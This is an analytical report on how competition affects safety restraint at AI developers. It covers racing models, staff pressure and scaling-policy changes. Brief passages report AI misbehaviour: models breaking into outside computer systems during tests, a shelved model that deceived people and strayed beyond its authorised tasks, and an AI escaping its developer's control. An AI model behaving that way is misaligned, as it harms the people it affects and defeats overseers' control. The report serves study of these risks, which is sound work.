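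Refusing that job could prevent some of the harm. In a second experiment, with 354 people, refusing made no difference because a computer filled any post that people left open. The harmful job moved money from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights lobby unpopular with the participants. Anyone who took the job could reduce the damage at a small cost to themselves, so a person who cared only about consequences should have wanted it. Yet people who hadn't lied for money in an earlier test declined to bid about a fifth of the time, compared with 3 percent of the time for those who had. In the last five rounds, the job paid about 1.6 times as much as a matching job that moved money the other way.

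Ziegler and colleagues found almost no restraint when rivals would do any harm a participant declined to do. Under the same condition, many of Schneider and colleagues' participants held back, possibly because the experiment made complicity visible by displaying each worker's photograph beside the jobs he or she had taken. Harmful conduct can therefore raise the wages a firm must pay simply because workers dislike being part of it, even if customers don't care and rivals would do all the same harm.

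### Who takes the job

The firm has to pay a premium because people troubled by its conduct stay away, so it ends up with those who are least troubled. If the drug company needed only ten chemists instead of 100, it could pay each of them an extra $2,000 a year and would get the ten who minded least. Its conduct would cost it $20,000 a year, and those chemists would be unlikely to object when the sales department played down the side effects.

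Besley and Ghatak's matching can work in the same direction, because their model doesn't require the mission to be good. A company that wants to sell as many pills as possible may attract people who sincerely believe that doctors undertreat pain. They will work hard and won't think they are doing harm.

The laboratory evidence is less gloomy than the theory. In the second experiment, people who had lied earlier chose the careful option at work, the one better for society, 16 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the others. The earlier liars were a little over half of the participants and held about three fifths of the harmful jobs. At those rates, sorting would lower the share of careful choices in harmful jobs only from about 27 to 25 percent. But workers in the harmful job actually took the careful option more often than those in the beneficial one, 34 percent of the time against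 17. Schneider and colleagues hadn't expected this. They suggest that the higher wage made the option easier to afford, or that people wanted to make up for having taken the job.

But that market had to fill four jobs from six people, which limited sorting. Sorting could be far stronger in an industry that needs only one in 20 of the people who could do its work.

The premium is also small compared with the profit from many harmful products. If pay makes up a fifth of a firm's costs, a 10 percent premium raises total costs by only 2 percent. Because workers respond to what they believe about an employer, a firm can also spend money on its image instead of changing its conduct. Schneider and colleagues note that tobacco companies have warned shareholders about difficulties in recruiting and have run image campaigns aimed at recruits, but the companies still sell cigarettes.

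### When staff can hold a firm back

One chemist who refuses to work on the painkiller at any wage has little effect. The company hires the next most willing person for an extra $20,200. If it pays everyone alike, its wage bill rises by about $20,000, or by $1 million if 50 chemists refuse. If more than 100 refuse, the company can't fill its posts at any wage unless it trains new chemists or recruits them from elsewhere. Staff therefore have most power when their skills are scarce and they act together. A sudden walkout also does more damage than the same number of departures spread over several years, because the company has no time to recruit.

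The effect of workers leaving depends on where they go. A chemist who leaves for another maker of the same drug hurts her old employer without protecting any patients. If she joins a more careful company, she may help it win customers from the careless one.

AI developers are unusually exposed to this kind of pressure because they compete for a small number of researchers, who can often move to a rival within weeks. In 2018, Google's employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a letter of protest and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

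Giving way cost the company little revenue in the short run. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, while the company's revenue was more than $100 billion a year. Executives had hoped, though, that it would lead to much larger military work. Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

Later protests at Google achieved less. In April 2024, the company dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons. By then Google had laid off thousands of staff and had less reason to worry about a few more leaving. That fits the labour-market explanation. But Nimbus was also a much larger contract than Maven, and a company can more easily punish employees for a sit-in than punish thousands for signing a letter.

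### What OpenAI's staff wanted

The strongest display of staff power at an AI developer came in a dispute over who should run the company, not in a demand for more safety. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left.

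The employees accused the board of endangering the company's mission, and many of them no doubt meant it. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been preparing a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and those shares would have been worth far less if the company collapsed. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal later concluded that concern about product safety had not motivated it, so the staff weren't rejecting a particular safety measure. But the episode showed how hard it would be for the board to use its legal power to slow the company down if the staff united against it.

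Employees who own shares have much the same interest as investors. An employee with $5 million in shares loses $500,000 if a delayed launch cuts the company's value by a tenth. Shares can therefore weaken a researcher's restraint just as profit-related pay weakens a manager's. The sums are now large. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

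Companies can also use shares to keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and its exit documents allowed it to cancel the shares of those who refused. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then abandoned the policy, and he kept his shares. His willingness to lose them is better evidence of concern about safety than signing a letter that nearly all of one's colleagues have signed.

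### Departures and pay offers

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in the same month and said the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees had founded with a stronger emphasis on safety. A departure like his penalises the old employer, but it also removes someone who would have argued for caution there and strengthens another company competing to build the same technology.

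Figures on staff turnover fit the idea that a reputation for care attracts workers. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of its recruits after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. But a young company with rapid hiring and rising shares would gain more people than it lost even if nobody cared about its values. DeepMind's retention rate was also almost as high as Anthropic's, although Google had by then dropped its weapons pledge.

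High pay can overcome much of workers' reluctance to join a firm. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited for a new AI laboratory with packages reportedly worth $100 million or more for a few researchers. Some accepted Meta's offers and others declined. Meta expected to spend more than $60 billion that year on data centres and other investment, so paying 1,000 researchers an extra $1 million each would have added less than 2 percent to that spending. Developers may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the coding and research, which would make each resignation easier to absorb.

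In February 2026, several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. One firm's refusal prevents more of this work if staff at rival firms can block it too. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, saying that it contained similar limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, resigned in March.

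The letters about Maven and the Pentagon's demands concerned who may use AI and for what. The signatories did not ask an employer to delay its next model. Turning down a military contract costs most employees very little, but a delay in a race to be first could cost them much of the value of their shares. That employees have stopped a contract is therefore weak evidence that they would, or could, slow such a race for the sake of safety.

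## Models and experiments on a safety race between AI developers

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a strict clinic can keep its patients by charging less. An AI developer that takes longer over safety may not be able to make up for the delay with lower prices, because the first company to build a far more capable system could win most of the market.

A safety race also differs from an ordinary product market in who gets hurt. A dangerous painkiller injures the people who take it, and a careful competitor may win them as customers. An advanced AI system that escaped its developer's control could ruin every company in the industry, including the careful ones. A developer has less reason to protect its future profits if a rival's accident may wipe them out.

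Developers also see only part of what their rivals are doing. A company may have a much stronger model in-house than the one it sells, so its competitors have to guess whether they are ahead or behind.

### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the model that many later papers start from. Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

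Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 both start with a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. The cut also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Since the gain exceeds the loss, both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

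With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so a team loses 0.002 from the same cut instead of 0.005. Safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Adding teams increases the danger because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each team wins less often when there are more of them.

If the two teams know each other's capabilities, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.3 without falling behind, because its rival could at best draw level by taking no precautions. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader can go no higher than 0.1. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds. The table shows the chance of disaster in this and other cases, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

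| | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, skill matters twice as much (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race has less reason to cut corners. With half the enmity, though, two teams are safer knowing both capabilities than knowing only their own. More teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, because then only weak teams take risks, and they seldom win in a large field.

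### Does a larger field make the race more dangerous?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion about the number of players. In his model, every player has a competing product, and the loosest player's restrictions determine the chance of a catastrophe that hits them all. A stricter player loses ground without making anybody safer. All the players therefore end up with the same restrictions, and the one keenest to win determines how loose they are.

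A developer that loosens its restrictions more than the others adds to the risk regardless of how many rivals it has, but it gains less from doing so when it has more rivals. In a simple version of the model, loosening restrictions by 1 percent raises a developer's chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points against one equal rival and by 0.16 points against four. Two competing developers are therefore the worst case if they fear the catastrophe more than they want the prize. A single developer with no rivals would be more careful than either of them.

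In Polborn's model, the outcome where every player drops all restrictions is also stable. One player's caution then no longer lowers the risk, so the replaceability claim is exactly true for each of them.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make the race more dangerous. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives.

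When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Dziuda works, reports her explanation that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of earning the winner $10 billion and a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm $20 billion. A firm on its own wouldn't build it, because it would expect to lose $2 billion. If a rival will build it anyway, the firm expects to lose $8 billion by staying out but only $5 billion by joining the race, assuming it has an even chance of winning and doesn't change the risk of disaster.

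This argument adds a profit motive to the replacement excuse, and it fails in the same way if the firm's entry makes disaster more likely. If entry raised the chance of disaster from 40 to 60 percent because both firms hurried, joining would cost the firm $10 billion, and it would do better to stay out.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, it makes AGI more dangerous.

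### How much speed comes from rivalry

A developer may go too fast because it wants to beat its rivals or because it ignores part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026) tries to separate these causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their models more capable. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three.

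Slowing down gives safety research more time, so each month of delay removes some danger. A developer accepts another month only if this reduction is large enough. In the model, the smallest reduction it will accept is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of developers and *r* is their monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, which gives about 8.3 percent a month. If the three followed a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent. Most of the difference, 7.5 points, comes from the contest for the prize. The other half a point arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger it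 adds.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each counts only its share of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 27 if developers already count the whole danger. The order matters because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to it. The contest explains about 65 percent of the gap, averaged over both orders.

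These sizes depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. The model is better evidence that the two motives reinforce each other than of how much each contributes in the real industry.

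It also tests the effect of one developer slowing alone to the pace of the common rule. The other two then reduce their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. Most of it follows from the assumption that each developer's own work creates a third of the danger, so the chance would drop to about 61 percent even if the other two did not respond.

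The prediction that rivals would slow down is less certain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect competitors to slow down if one firm can credibly commit to caution. But in Gan's model, competitors may speed up when one firm slows down slightly, if the prize is small compared with the rest of their business.

### When danger slows the race by itself

Since a catastrophe would ruin the developers too, a large enough risk might make them hold back without any rule requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and see what the other does. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety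 research.

Suppose that developing AI at top speed raises a firm's profits by 10 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 5 percent. Safety research moves at half that speed, and developing AI ahead of it carries a constant yearly risk of disaster.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow 2.5 percentage points a year faster. When the risk is below 2.5 percent a year, the extra growth outweighs it for both firms, so permanent pacing isn't stable. A firm that slows down alone gives up 5 points of growth. When the risk is above 5 percent, a firm with a lead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so all-out racing isn't stable. Between 2.5 and 5 percent, either pattern can be stable. Both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

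At the lowest risks, the two firms would choose racing over pacing even if they could sign a binding agreement, because they count only their own lost profits. Other people might find a 2 percent yearly chance of disaster intolerable. Rivalry therefore isn't the main obstacle to restraint in these cases. Even at a high risk, the leader keeps racing if the technology is already far ahead of safety research, because waiting for the research to catch up would cost too much.

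Secrecy makes pacing harder. When a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, it can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if that delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest, but teams in their model choose once and can't react, so knowing that a race is close only tempts them to cut corners. When firms can respond to what they see, they can also deter each other.

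In Gan's model, developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability research at once, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, publication is late and incomplete, and it also helps foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to release AI too early or too late. A first-mover advantage can make them rush, especially when their systems are technically similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' experience, and if others do the same, too few enter.

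### An experiment with a racing game

Whether people respond to a rival in these ways is partly an empirical matter. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as companies developing a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and earned these amounts:

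| Own choice | Rival chose Safe | Rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The amounts fit an earlier type of model, used in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), in which developers share a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed. Here the benefit is 4 units a round, developers who choose Unsafe move one and a half times as fast as those who choose Safe, and choosing Safe lowers a developer's payoff by 1 unit.

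A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

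The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The rules may help explain the first result, because in a nine-round race one Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. Even in the riskiest group, that choice brings only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

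The rival's last move mattered more. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one version of the analysis. In another, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed.

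Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both effects only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that a link between one round and the next doesn't prove cause. Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without one. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the findings apply to a developer that risks only its own losses. They don't show how people would act if one player's recklessness could ruin both.

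If companies copy each other as these players did, the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model is believable. But one company's unsafe move could also lead an otherwise careful company to act unsafely.

### Customers who pay for accidents

AI developers also sell to other businesses, where competition can favour safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies an AI system to several competing firms. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, leaving the agency with a damaged reputation or a fine. Both the agency and the developer can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training.

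Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it takes business from the others. If there are two agencies and customers see their services as close substitutes (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), one agency loses 40 cents for each dollar the other gains from a small safety improvement. An agency will therefore pay up to $1 million for an improvement that is worth only $600,000 to the two together. Gan's developers also race to take business from rivals, but in that model they do so by being faster rather than safer.

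The developer, by contrast, may spend too little on safety training, because the training benefits all its customers but the developer has to bargain with each over the price and recovers only part of the value. So the model doesn't show that competition among business customers makes the developer careful. It also doesn't include a race between developers, and it covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes.

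### Why the models disagree

Whether competition erodes restraint depends largely on who bears the harm. Tsoy's travel agency pays for its own accidents, so being careful gives it an advantage. In the race models, developers share the harm, so each has too little reason to prevent it. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, no one considers harm to the public beyond the developers' own losses. Even Gan's common rule, which serves the developers' joint profits, may therefore allow more danger than the public would accept.

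Another difference is whether buyers can see how safe a product is. A travel agency's customers notice bad advice and can go elsewhere next time. Buyers can't inspect an AI system that a developer is still training, and if the first serious failure is a catastrophe, it will be too late to switch developers. The race models mostly leave buyers out, which makes sense for a sudden loss of control but less so for faults that appear gradually in products already on sale.

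The models also differ on whether safety slows developers down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training doesn't make the AI less useful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes safety work as an "alignment tax" that slows development, and argues that the United States and China are keeping it as low as possible to go faster.

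Where safety does take time or computing power, requiring more of it may not remove the pressure to race. Gan raised the share of computing power that every developer devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent. The developers responded by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving none for customers, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety requirement lowered the chance to 4 percent.

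A company can face both kinds of incentive at once. Competition may push it to stop its chatbot from giving bad legal advice, because business customers would pay for the improvement, but also to shorten the tests on its next model.

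## How AI developers' restraint has held up under competition

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. By early 2026 all three policies made the developer's restraint depend partly on what its rivals did.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which worked by if-then rules. If a model became able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

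The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, a footnote also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's addition to the total risk would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the general rule against training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that made the risk acceptable.

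Anthropic dropped that rule on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This reasoning combines the replaceability claim with the "better us than them" argument. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

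The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It has replaced the old pledge with public safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months.

In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons besides competition. One was the difficulty of telling when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Anthropic also said that the federal government had shown little interest in safety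 rules, and that one company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards, such as security that could keep out the most capable state hackers.

A developer without rivals could have run into all of these problems, but it could have waited. Competition made waiting look unacceptable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while competitors went ahead.

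Anthropic's best defence is that it changed the rule openly. It could have kept the pledge and defined the higher levels so that it was sure to meet them, which would have protected nobody. Anthropic also points out that the old policy led it to build better safeguards, including filters that block questions about chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost.

Critics worry about what has replaced the pledge. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic also gave up its commitment before any rival forced it to, and no rival promised anything in return. If firms race partly because they expect each other to, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that announces it won't pause alone may encourage its rivals to race.

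The Risk Reports have at least exposed Anthropic to informed criticism. In "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report", METR (October 2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A critical review doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything, whereas under the 2023 pledge, failure to meet a safety standard was a reason to stop.

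### The appendix on competitors

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps three clauses that make some commitments depend on rivals. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

One clause applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it were six months ahead and considered a two-month lead insignificant, it would delay for at most four months, even if the model was still unsafe.

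Another commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those rivals' overall protection, and will delay until it can. The commitment does not apply if even one of those rivals cannot make that case.

Under the remaining clause, if a competitor adopts a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do at least as well, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so. As with execution drugs, firms follow their rivals most readily when doing so costs little.

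Neither clause requiring a delay applies when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is when race models predict the most danger. Both clauses also require good evidence about rivals' unreleased models, which is hard to get. Anthropic clarified in April that it was free to pause in other cases whenever it saw fit, and its current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Those decisions would depend on Anthropic's judgement at the time, when commercial pressure may be greatest.

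### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserve the right to do

OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommends its protections for the whole industry, and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

| Policy | When rivals matter | What the developer may do | Limits |
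|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, add no meaningful risk and stay safer than the rival |
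| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Hold back from adopting its own | No specific conditions |
| Anthropic, 2026 | From the outset | Do less than it recommends for the industry | Delay if clearly ahead, or if every close rival is careful |

OpenAI's clause is the narrowest, because a rival must act first and OpenAI must announce its response. But the requirement to stay safer than the rival is a weak limit. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80. OpenAI could let its own fall to 85 and still be safer. If another company then released a system that stopped only 70, OpenAI could drop to 75. It would then let through 25 dangerous requests in 100 instead of one, without ever being the least safe developer.

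The condition that OpenAI must not add meaningfully to the overall risk should prevent this, because OpenAI could take each step only if people with dangerous requests would otherwise have taken them to the weaker system. This is the replaceability claim again, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it was true.

### Did other developers follow Anthropic's example?

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. Anthropic claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt theirs.

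The order of events fits that claim but doesn't prove it. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting such policies to the whole industry in 2023. The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might well have written something similar without Anthropic's example. The policies' shared structure, which ties safeguards to danger thresholds, is better evidence of influence than the dates, though all three companies could have taken it from METR.

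There is a stronger case that the companies' frameworks influenced governments. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, as does the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Anthropic claims only that the principles behind the frameworks "helped to inform" early policy. Legislators could require such plans more easily because the largest companies already had them.

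These rules do more to keep the plans in place than to keep them strict. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change, but the developer chooses most of the content. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after the law took effect. A rival can still save money by adopting a weak plan.

### Outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies nearly always became much more interested in that practice. He is describing labour-market pressure on employers, though he has an interest in the account and gives no examples.

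Embedding outside evaluators in a developer, with access much like an employee's, is a recent practice that may have spread in this way. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in an earlier essay in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026) that six METR staff had such access. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

About a month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

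It is reasonable to guess that Anthropic's announcement influenced OpenAI's, but the order of the two doesn't prove it, and other explanations fit too. Several developers had just disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests, and both companies had promised the White House that they would use independent auditors. OpenAI had also given researchers from METR and Redwood Research three weeks of deep access to its monitoring systems before Anthropic's announcement.

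Secrecy makes it hard for companies to sustain a slower pace, so evaluators can make restraint last longer by telling rivals and the public whether a company is keeping its promises. A report on one company's safeguards would help even if it were a month old, but an evaluator would help much less if it were not allowed to publish how capable the company's in-house models are.

### Models held back

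A developer gives up more by withholding a product than by publishing a policy. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It offered the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

Anthropic's lead lasted only weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that it did about as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's hacking tests. OpenAI put safeguards on what ordinary users could do with GPT-5.5, so the public didn't get everything that Anthropic had withheld.

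Models with downloadable weights are a greater threat to this kind of restraint, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model later. The strongest of these models are Chinese, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If that gap held, attackers could expect to download a model comparable to Mythos Preview around the end of 2026.

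A seven-month delay is still useful if people spend it repairing software. Withholding a model may also lengthen it. Some Chinese developers have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, which they can't easily do with a model that few people can use. In "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." (Reuters, November 2026), one American official said Washington saw this practice as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

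Anthropic later found a way to sell most of what it had withheld. In November 2026 it released one underlying model under two names (Anthropic, November 2026, "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2"). Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic loses far fewer sales this way than by withholding the model, so competition puts less pressure on it to lift the restrictions.

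OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, according to "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

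In this case, a rival's equally capable model wouldn't necessarily have caused the same harm, because it might not have had the same faults. A deceptive model would also have hurt OpenAI's customers, so the company had a commercial reason to hold it back. Doing so seems to have had a modest cost, since GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, a few weeks after the cancelled release.

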